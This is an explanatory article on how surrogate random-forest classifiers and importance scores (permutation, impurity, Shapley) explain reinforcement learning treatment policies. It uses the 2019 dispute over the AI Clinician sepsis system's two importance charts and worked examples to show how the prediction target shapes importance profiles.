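# Explaining reinforcement learning agents with surrogate classifiers: why different target actions give different importance profiles

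## Policies, surrogate classifiers and importance profiles

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do in each situation to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. Researchers have applied it to hospital records to look for better treatments for critically ill patients. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) found 21 such studies published between 2010 and 2019, most of them about drug doses. Such a study produces a treatment policy, a rule that recommends what to do for every condition a patient might be in. The policy is usually a very large table or a neural network, neither of which a doctor can read like a guideline.

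A common way of explaining such a policy is to draw two bar charts, one for what doctors did and one for what the algorithm recommends. Both list the same patient variables, such as lactate, blood pressure and urine output, and the length of each bar shows how much a variable matters. Researchers have disagreed about whether the two charts should match for the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system for sepsis, the condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Jeter, Josef and colleagues argued in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the charts should be essentially identical. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who built the system, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that they should look different.

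### States, actions, rewards and values

For a patient with sepsis in an intensive care unit, the *state* describes the patient at one point in time, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and whether a ventilator is running. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes each state with 48 clinical variables, summarised every four hours. An *action* is the treatment for one four-hour period. The study covers intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Each treatment has five dose levels, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions.

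A *policy* gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s under policy π. The simplest form of a policy is a table with one row per state. Liu and colleagues compare a policy to a clinical protocol.

The *reward* is a number that records how well things went. Many sepsis studies set it to zero until the end of the stay, then assign a positive number if the patient survived or a negative number of the same size if the patient died. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the whole stay. The algorithm usually multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for somewhat less.

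*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) defines the value of a state under a policy, V(s), as the expected return if treatment starts in that state and follows the policy from then on. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from giving treatment a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, with no discounting. A policy under which 70% of patients survive then has a value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, and one under which 60% survive has a value of 20. If the estimates of Q are good, an algorithm can improve a policy by switching, in each state, to the action with the highest Q. The value of a dose therefore depends on what follows over the next hours and days, including later treatments.

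### Two policies for the same patients

A program can learn a video game by trial and error, but Riachi and colleagues note that trying out policies on patients is infeasible or even unethical, so researchers work from old records. Each row of the data holds a patient's state in one period and the action that clinicians took. These actions make up the *clinicians' policy*, also called the behaviour policy. It is a pattern pooled over many doctors and may not describe any one doctor's practice.

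From the same rows the algorithm computes a different policy, the *learned policy*. Recorded treatment may have been poor, and the purpose of the exercise is to do better than the records, so the learned policy will depart from the clinicians' policy wherever another action has a higher estimated value. Researchers can then apply the learned policy to every state in the records. Each row now has two actions attached to it, one that clinicians took and one that the policy recommends, as in this invented example:

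| Period | Lactate (mmol/L) | Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | Urine in 4 hours (mL) | Clinicians gave a vasopressor | Learned policy recommends a vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 58 | 40 | yes | yes |
| B | 1.2 | 82 | 310 | no | no |
| C | 2.6 | 67 | 90 | no | yes |
| D | 1.5 | 71 | 260 | yes | no |

The patient variables are the same for both policies. Only the last two columns can differ, and they do so for periods C and D. The states in the table arose under the doctors' treatment, so the column of recommendations shows what the learned policy advises in situations that the doctors' decisions helped create. It does not show how a patient's condition would have changed if the learned policy had been followed from the start.

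A learned policy is worth examining before anyone relies on it. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) urge researchers to do so because a badly chosen reward or an error in preparing the data can lead to poor decisions even when the evaluation is otherwise perfect. For instance, if the reward covers only blood pressure targets, the policy may recommend excessive doses of vasopressors and cause long-term harm.

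### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. It works like a flow chart in which each step compares one variable with a threshold. For example, a tree for vasopressors might first check whether mean arterial pressure is below 65 mm Hg, then check lactate for the patients below that threshold and urine output for the rest. Every path ends in a leaf, which holds an answer. To build the tree, a program starts with all the training cases in one group, tries many variables and thresholds, and keeps the split that comes closest to separating the treated cases from the untreated ones. It then splits each new group in the same way. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) traces a path through a tree that imitates an agent playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man,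 reaching the leaf for action 7 after three comparisons. The path is easy to follow but tells a human player little, because its variables are unnamed numbers that a neural network extracted from the screen. If they were clinical variables, the path would read as a treatment rule.

Single trees tend to fit chance patterns in their training data. A random forest reduces this problem by combining many trees, often several hundred. Each tree grows from its own random sample of the cases, drawn with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. At each split, the program also considers only a random subset of the variables, which makes the trees less alike. The forest's prediction for a new patient is the most common prediction among its trees. Forests usually predict better than single trees, but they are harder to read because nobody can follow hundreds of trees at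 once. Researchers who use a forest to explain something therefore need a summary of it, usually a score for each variable.

### The two-classifier recipe

The procedure behind the two bar charts is short:

1. Take the patient variables for every period in the records as inputs.
2. Take one policy's actions in those periods as labels, beginning with the clinicians' policy.
3. Fit a random forest that predicts the labels from the inputs.
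4. Score each variable by how much it contributes to the forest's predictions.
5. Draw the scores as a bar chart.
6. Keep the inputs, replace the labels with the learned policy's actions, and repeat steps 3 to 5.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, used this method with a test set of 2,752 hospital admissions covering 28,417 days. The dependent variable, or *target*, was the doctors' actual prescription for one chart and the model's recommended action for the other. Each forest is a *surrogate classifier*, which researchers train to reproduce a decision-maker's actions and then inspect in the decision-maker's place. The list of scores it produces is an *importance profile*.

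Two choices in the recipe limit what the charts can show. One is how finely the target divides the actions. According to the original figure caption, which Jeter and colleagues quote, the AI Clinician's forests predicted only whether a patient received, or should have received, a drug, "regardless of the dose". Tan and colleagues instead predict the dose level, using four forests, one for each combination of drug and policy. If a learned policy gave fluids to the same patients as the doctors did but doubled the amount, forests with a yes/no target would be trained on identical labels for both policies, and the charts would not show the difference.

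The other choice is which variables to include. Guo and colleagues' treatment model received patients' diagnoses as input, but the forests meant to explain it did not, so neither chart could show that the diagnoses mattered to the model. When the team trained a version without them, the overlap between its recommendations and the doctors' prescriptions fell from 0.311 to 0.223 on a scale from 0 to 1.

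Researchers score the variables in several ways. *Permutation importance*, which Tan and colleagues use, measures how much accuracy falls after shuffling one variable's values among the cases, so that each patient has, say, another patient's lactate. If accuracy hardly changes, the forest was making little use of lactate. *Impurity importance* adds up how much the splits on a variable reduced the mixing of labels as the trees grew. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, is a variable's average contribution to an output over all the orders in which the variables could be added. These scores measure somewhat different things and need not rank the variables alike. Permutation and impurity scores also don't show the direction of an effect. A high score for lactate means that the forest relies on lactate to reproduce the labels, but not whether high lactate makes treatment more or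 less likely.

### Fidelity

An importance profile describes a forest, and it describes a policy only to the extent that the forest behaves like that policy. *Fidelity* measures this as the percentage of states in which a surrogate classifier gives the same action as the policy it stands for. It does not measure whether the actions are good, so a forest that matched a harmful policy in 99% of states would be an excellent surrogate. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, stresses that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce the errors of the model it stands for, so fidelity and accuracy about real outcomes need separate checks.

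A high percentage can also mean very little. Suppose a policy recommends a vasopressor in one period out of ten. A classifier that answers "no" every time agrees with the policy in 90% of periods, although it uses no patient variable whatever, and shuffling any variable would leave its accuracy unchanged. Burger's remedy is to compare the surrogate with a simple reference predictor:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement with the policy) / (reference's disagreement with the policy)

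A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the policy, and 0 means no improvement on the reference. Burger measures disagreement as the average squared difference between predicted probabilities, which for yes/no answers is the share of cases where the two differ. A forest with 94% fidelity in the vasopressor example therefore has a skill of only 1 − 0.06/0.10 = 0.4, which is useful to know when reading its importance profile.

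### Explaining one decision and explaining a policy

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts methods by whether they try to explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action in a given state. Surrogates belong with the methods for whole policies, and half of the 34 surrogate studies in the survey use decision trees. A decision tree also explains single actions, because one can read off the path that led to each action. The two-classifier recipe loses this benefit because it uses a forest instead of a tree and then reduces the forest to a list of scores.

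The remaining list covers all patients and all periods, so it can hide a variable that is decisive for only a few of them. For example, a policy might withhold fluids whenever potassium is above a limit that 2% of cases exceed. Shuffling potassium moves most of those cases below the limit and about as many others above it, so the policy's action changes in at most about 4% of cases. Potassium therefore gets a low importance score, even though it is the only reason the policy withholds fluids from patients above the limit.

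A surrogate can approximate a model's overall behaviour or a single decision, and *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, supports both. For a global surrogate, the user trains a decision tree on the labels that the opaque model predicts instead of the original labels. For a local surrogate, the user generates a neighbourhood of cases similar to the one being explained, has the opaque model label them, and trains the tree only on those. The explanation is then valid only for the case being explained.

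Even then, the surrogate may fit worst at the case it is supposed to explain. Burger trained a neural network on simulated data with two variables and picked 50 points where the network scored two classes almost equally. Around each point, Burger fitted a simple logistic model to the network's outputs for 3,000 randomly generated neighbours and tested it on 4,500 others. Average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhoods but only 0.258 close to the points. Only about 4% of the neighbours are that close, so errors there barely affect the overall average. Such points are probably a hard test for a simple surrogate, and the gap may well be smaller elsewhere. But a treatment policy has such points too, where a slightly different patient would get a different recommendation, and doctors have most reason to ask for an explanation in those cases.

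## The 2019 dispute over the AI Clinician's two charts

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented the system whose charts started the dispute in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In the abstract, they promised "individualized and clinically interpretable treatment decisions", and in the supplement they offered a pair of importance profiles as evidence of interpretability. How the system chooses a dose partly determines what such profiles can show.

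### From hospital records to a list of doses

*Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*, Komorowski's 2019 doctoral thesis, describes the design in detail. The team built the system from 17,083 admissions of patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from a teaching hospital in Boston. They used 80% of the data to compute the policy and kept the rest for testing. For each admission they extracted up to 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and the drugs the patient was already receiving, and grouped the measurements into four-hour steps. Within each step, they averaged repeated measurements such as heart rate and summed quantities such as urine output.

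A policy needs an action for every state, and 48 variables can combine in too many ways to list. Dividing just the 45 continuous variables into 100 ranges each would give 10^90 states. The team therefore used k-means clustering to group similar four-hour records into 750 states. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, here 750, assigns each record to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The team also added two end states, for survival and death. Before clustering, they rescaled the variables to give them similar weight, so magnesium counts about as much as blood pressure in determining a patient's state. Komorowski acknowledges that a clinician would weight them differently.

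To define the 25 actions, the team sorted the non-zero doses of each drug into four groups of equal size and added a fifth level for no drug. Doctors gave no vasopressor in 83% of the four-hour steps and no fluids in 23%.

The program then estimated what each treatment leads to. For every state and dose combination, it counted which states the patients moved to next and turned the counts into probabilities. The team discarded combinations that occurred five times or fewer, so the system can recommend only treatments that doctors had tried several times in that state. A stay ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was still alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, and every earlier step had a reward of zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of an action is

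Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

The sum runs over all states s′ that can follow state s. T is the estimated probability of moving to s′, and r(s′) is +100 for survival, −100 for death and 0 for any other state. V is zero once a stay has ended.

The team used policy iteration to find the best policy. This algorithm starts with some action for every state and computes the value V of each state, assuming treatment follows those actions. In each state, it then switches to the available action with the highest Q. These switches change the values, so the algorithm recomputes them and repeats the process until no switch would raise Q.

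The finished policy is a list of 750 dose combinations. For a new patient, the program finds the nearest centre and looks up its entry. The list is easy to print, but a doctor can't check it like a guideline, because each entry links a dose to the average values of dozens of variables. The overall tendency is easier to see. The policy recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than patients actually received. The team tested it on the eRI database, using records from 128 American intensive care units. In 7% of those records, patients received a low dose of fluids with a vasopressor, and the policy would have raised the share to 20%.

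### The charts and a variable they left out

The two charts are in Supplementary Figure 2 of the 2018 paper by Komorowski and colleagues. Jeter and colleagues quote part of the caption. A figure in Komorowski's thesis, drawn from the eRI records, has almost the same caption, including the steps that the quotation omits. Komorowski's team applied the two-classifier recipe with yes/no targets to fluids and vasopressors separately, training four forests in total.

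They scored the variables by permutation importance on "out-of-bag" cases. The program tested each tree on the records left out of its random sample, then averaged the results over all the trees. Lactate, mean blood pressure and urine output stood out, and Komorowski concluded that the recommendations were clinically interpretable because they relied mainly on sensible parameters.

The fluid forests did not receive the current fluid dose, and the vasopressor forests did not receive the current vasopressor dose. The doctors' forests had to exclude the current dose because it is the value they predict. The AI Clinician itself, however, uses current doses to assign patients to states. In a separate test on the eRI records, Komorowski deleted half the values of one variable at a time and counted how many records were still assigned to the right state. Total fluid output had the largest effect,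 followed by fluid intake over four hours, white blood cell count, chloride and sodium.

That ranking and the charts can both be right, although they look very different. A patient who moves to another state may well get the same recommendation, because the 750 states share only 25 possible actions. The omission still matters for the fluid charts, because fluid intake helps determine a patient's state, which determines the dose. The charts could not have shown this influence, however large it was. The conclusion about sensible parameters therefore covers only the variables that the team kept.

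### The critique and the question of single decisions

Jeter and colleagues published their critique in February 2019, and most of it concerns whether the AI Clinician would save lives. They pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs to anyone had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 models the team built, which suggested to them that the evaluation was faulty. Komorowski and colleagues replied in March that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest, and that the AI Clinician's estimate does not have this bias. The charts don't measure how good a policy is, so they can't settle this disagreement.

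A shorter part of the critique makes three objections to the charts. Jeter and colleagues argue that the method shows only what drives the difference between the two policies, that the charts should be the same, and that neither chart explains any single decision.

The two sides came closest to agreeing on whether the method explains single decisions. Jeter and colleagues wrote that an importance profile covers all patients and all time points, so it does not explain why the system recommends a particular dose. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that their method does not provide interpretability for an individual patient. This was a significant concession, because the 2018 abstract had described the decisions as both individualized and interpretable. The charts could support a claim about the policy as a whole, but a doctor has to decide whether to follow a recommendation for a particular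 patient.

A chart of the whole policy can miss unexpected recommendations in individual states, as an example from the thesis shows. In the group of records that Komorowski labels state 2, patients had an average arterial pressure of about 101 mm Hg, well above the level at which doctors normally consider vasopressors. They had also already accumulated about 20 litres of fluid. Doctors mostly gave them more fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommends almost a litre of fluid in four hours and a fairly high dose of vasopressor, which Komorowski calls unexpected.

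The model recommended this combination because of how one patient's record ended. Only 2.4% of the patients in this state had received the combination, but 12.5% of those went straight to the survival state, compared with 3% of the patients who received the most common treatment. Komorowski found that the 12.5% came from a single patient, whose data collection had stopped while they were still on high doses of both drugs. The patient was alive at 90 days, so the model treated survival as the immediate result of the last recorded dose and assigned the full +100 to that dose. Komorowski found this error by following the transitions out of a single state. A policy could depend on lactate, blood pressure and urine output in all 750 states and still contain errors of this kind.

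The thesis also sketches a method for individual patients. It finds the 500 records most similar to the patient's, sorts them by the dose given, and compares mortality across doses. If patients who received about the recommended dose survived most often, a doctor might have more confidence in the recommendation. Komorowski presents a hand-picked example and notes that the method evaluates only the next dose, not the treatment that follows.

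### What the charts were for

The reply is harder to follow on the purpose of the charts. Jeter and colleagues had criticized the method for revealing only the top factors behind the discrepancy between the two policies. Their example was an invented policy that treats most patients as doctors do but withdraws treatment from those with many other illnesses. Komorowski and colleagues quoted the criticism and answered, "This was the intended purpose." They thought the invented policy showed very well why their method was appropriate.

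In the same passage, though, they said they wanted to know which parameters lead to a given decision, whether to give a drug or to withhold it. That is a different goal from explaining where the two policies differ, because a variable can be decisive for both policies without accounting for any difference between them. If doctors and the AI Clinician both withheld vasopressors from everyone with high blood pressure, blood pressure would matter a great deal to each policy, but it would not explain any disagreement about the remaining patients. A forest trained on the doctors' actions also has no information about what the AI Clinician would have done, so a chart drawn from it can't show the discrepancy. Komorowski and colleagues seem to have accepted a description of their method that does not fit what they did.

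### Should the charts match?

The sharpest disagreement was about why the two charts differed. Jeter and colleagues wrote that in a binary classification task the plots "should be essentially identical". They attributed the differences to the random forest method, which involves chance at several points, and concluded that these had little to do with the importance of any variable.

Komorowski and colleagues answered that the forests "should look different", since they predict different dependent variables. They supported this with a table of four cases, which looks like this with yes and no in place of 1 and 0:

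| Case | Patient variables | Doctors gave the drug | AI Clinician recommended the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not specified | no | yes |
| 2 | not specified | yes | yes |
| 3 | not specified | no | no |
| 4 | not specified | yes | no |

In the table, both forests receive the same patient variables but have to learn different answers in cases 1 and 4. They may therefore rely on different variables.

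It does not show how often the answers differed in the real data. Elsewhere in the reply, Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states the recommended treatment was rare or absent, which suggests much disagreement. But every dose combination is a separate action in these figures, whereas the forests' targets did not include the dose. The yes/no labels may therefore have agreed much more often than the doses.

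The table also gives no values for the patient variables. An importance score measures how strongly a forest's predictions depend on variables such as lactate and blood pressure, and it can't be calculated from the predictions alone. The table therefore shows that the two targets differed, but a further argument is needed to show that this led to different charts.

### One classifier or two

If each chart comes from its own forest, the claim that the charts should be identical looks like a plain mistake, because two yes/no questions about the same patients can depend on quite different variables. For example, blood oxygen would help one forest predict who is on a ventilator, and blood glucose would help another predict who receives insulin.

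The claim makes more sense if Jeter and colleagues had a different procedure in mind. This is conjecture, because they never describe such a procedure, but the wording of the caption allows it. In their quotation, the forests predict whether drugs "were (clinicians policy) or should have been (AI policy) administered". A reader can take "were given" and "should have been given" as two classes. One classifier per drug would then distinguish the patients the doctors treated from those the AI Clinician would have treated.

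In the reply's table, case 4 would have the label "were given" and case 1 the label "should have been given". Case 3 would drop out, because neither policy treats the patient. Case 2 would appear once under each label with the same patient variables, so no classifier could predict its label better than by guessing. The classifier could do better only where the policies disagree, and its most important variables would be the ones that identify those cases. Jeter and colleagues describe the method this way when they complain that it reveals only the discrepancy between the policies. The best reason to take the conjecture seriously is that it accounts for two of their objections.

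It would also make them right about the charts. A single two-class classifier has one importance profile, because swapping which class is called "yes" changes neither its overall error nor the rise in error after shuffling lactate. The Matlab function for calculating such scores, MathWorks' *oobPermutedPredictorImportance*, returns one number per variable for the whole forest. Some other programs also measure the loss of accuracy within each class, and those scores can differ, but the thesis describes an overall score. If someone grew the forest twice and charted the scores each time, any difference between the charts would come from the random steps in growing the trees.

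The AI Clinician's team, however, used a different procedure. In the thesis, Komorowski gives the target as "drug on or off" and compares the results for clinicians with those for the AI policy. The corrected thesis is dated 6 February 2019, two days before the critique, so this description was not a response to it. In their reply, the team also refer to two random forest models with different dependent variables. The single classifier can therefore at most explain how Jeter and colleagues came to their view. They may equally have assumed, without a particular procedure in mind, that two yes/no tasks with the same inputs must have the same important variables.

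Komorowski and colleagues were right to reject the claim that the charts have to match, because each policy has its own forest. But they went too far when they wrote that the forests should look different. Suppose doctors gave vasopressors whenever mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mm Hg, and the AI Clinician recommended them below 70. The two would disagree about every patient between those levels, yet both charts would show all the importance on blood pressure.

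Another pair of charts in the thesis comes fairly close to this. Komorowski repeated the analysis for vasopressors on CCHIC, a database from 11 English intensive care units. Doctors there gave vasopressors in about 52% of the records, and the policy recommended them in about 50%. One forest predicted the doctors' decisions and the other predicted the policy's, and both ranked blood pressure and severity of illness highest. The doses differed much more. Doctors used the two highest dose levels in 10% of the records, and the policy recommended them in 24%. The charts could not show this difference because the forests' labels recorded only whether a vasopressor was given or recommended. Komorowski urges caution about this database because some infusion rates were apparently in the wrong units. Similar overall rates also do not mean that both policies chose the same patients.

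## How an importance score depends on the target

The four-case table in the reply by Komorowski and colleagues lacks patient variables, but a small invented example can supply them. Suppose two yes/no variables describe each patient, low blood pressure (L) and high lactate (K). Half of the patients have low pressure and, independently, half have high lactate. Clinicians give a vasopressor to every patient with low pressure and to nobody else. The learned policy recommends one for every patient with low pressure, high lactate or both.

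| Low pressure (L) | High lactate (K) | Share of patients | Clinicians treat if L | Learned policy treats if L or K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1/4 | yes | yes |
| yes | no | 1/4 | yes | yes |
| no | yes | 1/4 | no | yes |
| no | no | 1/4 | no | no |

The policies disagree only about the patients in the third row, a quarter of the total. Suppose also that each surrogate classifier has unlimited training data and reproduces its policy perfectly. Then neither chance nor poor fidelity can affect the scores, so any difference between the two importance profiles comes from the targets.

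### Permutation importance

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for importance scores, define permutation importance as the difference between two average losses. In slightly simplified notation, the score of variable j is

PI_j = E[loss(Y, f(X⁽ʲ⁾))] − E[loss(Y, f(X))]

X stands for a patient's variables, f for the classifier and Y for the target, here the action the classifier should predict. X⁽ʲ⁾ is X with the value of variable j replaced by another patient's, and E is the average over patients. The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate.

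The target affects this score both directly, as Y in the loss, and through f, because the classifier is trained to predict the target. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the measure, and one of its examples used 16 votes by each of 435 members of the US Congress to predict whether the member was a Republican or a Democrat. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate, and a forest trained on that vote alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16. If the target had been the members' age, the same vote might have had no importance.

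In the vasopressor example, the clinicians' classifier makes no errors before shuffling. Shuffling pressure gives a patient a different value half of the time, and each different value flips the prediction, so the error rises to 1/2. Shuffling lactate leaves the error at 0, so the clinicians' profile for pressure and lactate is (1/2, 0).

For the learned policy, pressure matters only in the half of patients without high lactate, since the others receive the drug anyway. When lactate isn't high, the replacement pressure value differs from the original half of the time, so the error rises to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The same calculation applies to lactate, so the profile is (1/4, 1/4).

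The pressure score is half as large for the learned policy, even though that policy still treats every patient with low pressure. The score is lower because a second reason for treatment makes the first redundant in many patients. A reader could easily misread the shorter bar as showing that the learned policy responds less to low pressure when it occurs.

Researchers also scale the score in different ways. Breiman reported the rise in error as a percentage of the original error. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the loss after shuffling by the loss before it, though they also discuss subtracting one from the other. Such ratios depend on how hard the target is to predict. Suppose shuffling lactate raises the error from 20% to 30% for one target and from 2% to 12% for another. The difference is ten percentage points for each, but the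 ratios are 1.5 and 6. In the vasopressor example, the ratio is undefined because the original error is zero.

### Impurity importance

The formula for impurity importance in Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees* (2013), is

Imp_j = (1/N) × Σ p(t) × [i(t) − p_left × i(t_left) − p_right × i(t_right)]

The sum runs over every split t on variable j in all N trees, and p(t) is the share of training cases that reach the split. The function i measures how mixed the target's values are in a group of cases. The bracketed term is therefore the reduction in mixing when split t divides its cases into two groups, which receive the shares p_left and p_right.

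One common measure of mixing is Shannon entropy. If a share q of the patients in a group receive the drug, the entropy is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Mixing is 0 bits when all patients in the group have the same label and 1 bit when exactly half of them get the drug. Every i in the formula depends on the target's labels. The labels also determine which splits the trees contain, because the program picks the splits that reduce mixing the most. A new target can therefore change both the trees and the credit for each split.

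### What the scores add up to

A sum over hundreds of trees is hard to interpret, but Louppe and colleagues proved that it has a simple meaning for an idealised forest. All variables in this forest have a limited number of categories. At each split, the program picks a variable at random from those it has not yet used on that path, without looking at the labels, and makes one branch for every category. It continues until it has used all the variables. There are infinitely many trees and training cases. The importance of variable X_j is then

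Imp_j = Σ_k 1 / [C(p, k) × (p − k)] × Σ_B I(X_j; Y | B)

Here p is the number of variables and k runs from 0 to p − 1. The inner sum covers every set B of k other variables, and C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of p. The conditional mutual information I(X_j; Y | B) is the average number of bits by which learning X_j reduces the entropy of the target Y for someone who already knows the variables in B. The weights make each size of B count equally towards the total.

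Louppe and colleagues also proved that the scores of all variables add up to I(X₁, …, X_p; Y), the information the inputs together carry about the target. A variable gets a score of zero only if it adds no information about the target, no matter which other inputs one already knows.

With two variables, the formula reduces to

Imp_L = ½ I(L; Y) + ½ I(L; Y | K)

Clinicians treat half of the patients, so the entropy of their action is 1 bit. Knowing the pressure removes all of this entropy, whether or not one already knows the lactate level. Knowing the lactate level removes none, so the importance profile for pressure and lactate is (1, 0).

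The learned policy treats three quarters of the patients, so its action has an entropy of H(3/4) = 0.811 bits. If a patient has low pressure, the action is certain; otherwise it depends on lactate and has an entropy of 1 bit. The average remaining entropy is 0.5 bits, so pressure alone provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. Once lactate is known, the remaining entropy is 0.5 bits, and pressure removes all of it. The importance of pressure is the average of these two contributions, (0.311 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.41 bits, and lactate has the same score.

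The two scores add up to 0.81 bits, less than the clinicians' 1 bit, because the actions of a policy that treats three quarters of patients are easier to guess before seeing any patient variable. The total length of the bars thus depends on how often a policy treats, so the difference between two charts may only partly reflect which variables the policies use. Rescaling both profiles to add up to 1 would remove the difference in totals, leaving (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2).

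Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician's two charts differed because of the random forest method. Chance may have contributed to the differences in the published charts, but the result above shows that two yes/no targets with the same inputs can have different profiles even with infinitely many trees and cases, when no chance variation remains in the scores.

Louppe and colleagues checked their theorem on a seven-segment calculator display. The inputs were the seven segments, each lit or dark, and the target was the digit, with all ten digits equally likely. They built 10,000 fully random trees, and every score came within 0.004 bits of its theoretical value. The scores added up to 3.321 bits, which is log₂ 10, because the segments identify the digit with certainty. The lower right segment had the lowest score, about 0.22 bits.

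Changing the target can greatly rearrange the profile for the same display. The lower right segment is dark only for the digit 2, so if the target were whether the digit is a 2, this segment alone would determine the answer. Its score would go from the lowest to the highest, although the inputs and the ten possible displays would be the same.

### Ordinary forests

Real forests differ from the idealised one because the program compares several variables at each split and picks the best. A strong variable can then keep a weaker one from ever being used near the top of a tree, which Louppe and colleagues call masking. The scores still depend on the target, but they no longer include every term in the formula, which can distort comparisons between two targets.

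In *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) constructed an example with two yes/no inputs and two yes/no targets. The first input carries more information about the first target than about the second, both alone (0.091 against 0.002 bits) and when the other input is known (0.269 against 0.243 bits). As expected, its score in fully random trees would be higher for the first target (about 0.18 bits) than for the second (about 0.12 bits).

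If the program always picks the best split, the order reverses. For the first target, the tree splits on this input at the top, where it provides only 0.091 bits. For the second target, the tree splits on the other input first and on this one lower down, where it provides 0.243 bits. Someone comparing the two charts would conclude that the input matters more to the second target, although it is more informative about the first in every context. The AI Clinician's charts used permutation importance, so this particular reversal does not apply to them, but it is a reason for caution with charts based on impurity.

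Part of the difficulty is that variables can interact. Scornet (2020) proved in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that impurity importance divides the variance of the output cleanly among the variables if they are independent and do not interact. Scornet regards a variable's importance as ill-defined when there are interactions.

Even the learned policy in the vasopressor example has an interaction, because the effect of pressure depends on lactate. If treatment counts as 1 and no treatment as 0, the variance of the policy's action is 3/16. Pressure alone accounts for 1/16, lactate alone for 1/16, and their interaction for 1/16. In a single tree that splits on pressure first, pressure receives an importance of 1/16 and lactate 2/16. These values are reversed in a tree that splits on lactate first. The two variables receive equal importance only when the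 forest averages over both kinds of tree.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value deals with combinations by averaging over every order in which the variables could be added. For a variable j out of p variables, it is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of other variables, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The function v assigns a number to each set, so the last bracket is the change in v when variable j is added to S. The target affects the score only through v, which researchers have defined in several ways.

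*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which explains one prediction at a time. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's expected output given only the patient's values for the variables in S. This calculation doesn't use the action recorded for that patient, so the target affects a SHAP value only through the model trained to predict it.

The two policies disagree about a patient with normal pressure and high lactate. The clinicians' policy has an expected output of 1/2 when neither feature is known and 0 once pressure is known, so pressure gets a value of −1/2 and lactate gets 0. The learned policy's expected output starts at 3/4. If pressure is added first, the expected output falls to 1/2, and adding lactate then raises it to 1. If lactate is added first, it rises to 1, and adding pressure doesn't change it. Averaging the changes over the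 two orders gives pressure −1/8 and lactate +3/8.

A SHAP bar chart usually shows the average magnitude of these values over all patients. This gives (1/2, 0) for the clinicians' policy and (1/4, 1/4) for the learned policy.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the same formula to predictive power. In their method, SAGE, v(S) is how much the average loss falls when the model can use the variables in S instead of making the same prediction for everyone. The target now enters twice, as in permutation importance, through the trained model and through the loss. For a perfect classifier and a loss based on entropy, v(S) equals the mutual information between S and the target. The result is the formula of Louppe and colleagues, and Sutera and colleagues confirmed that the idealised tree scores are Shapley values.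 Three measures with different origins thus depend on the target in closely related ways:

| Score | Where the target enters | Clinicians (pressure, lactate) | Learned policy (pressure, lactate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Training labels and loss | 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Idealised tree importance, in bits | Mixing of labels at each split | 1, 0 | 0.41, 0.41 |
| Average size of SHAP values | Training labels only | 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

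Covert and colleagues also state that if a variable adds at least as much predictive power for one target as for another, whatever other variables the model already has, its SAGE score for the first target is guaranteed to be at least as high. Pressure meets this condition in the example because it adds 1 bit about the clinicians' action in both contexts, but only 0.31 or 0.5 bits about the learned policy's.

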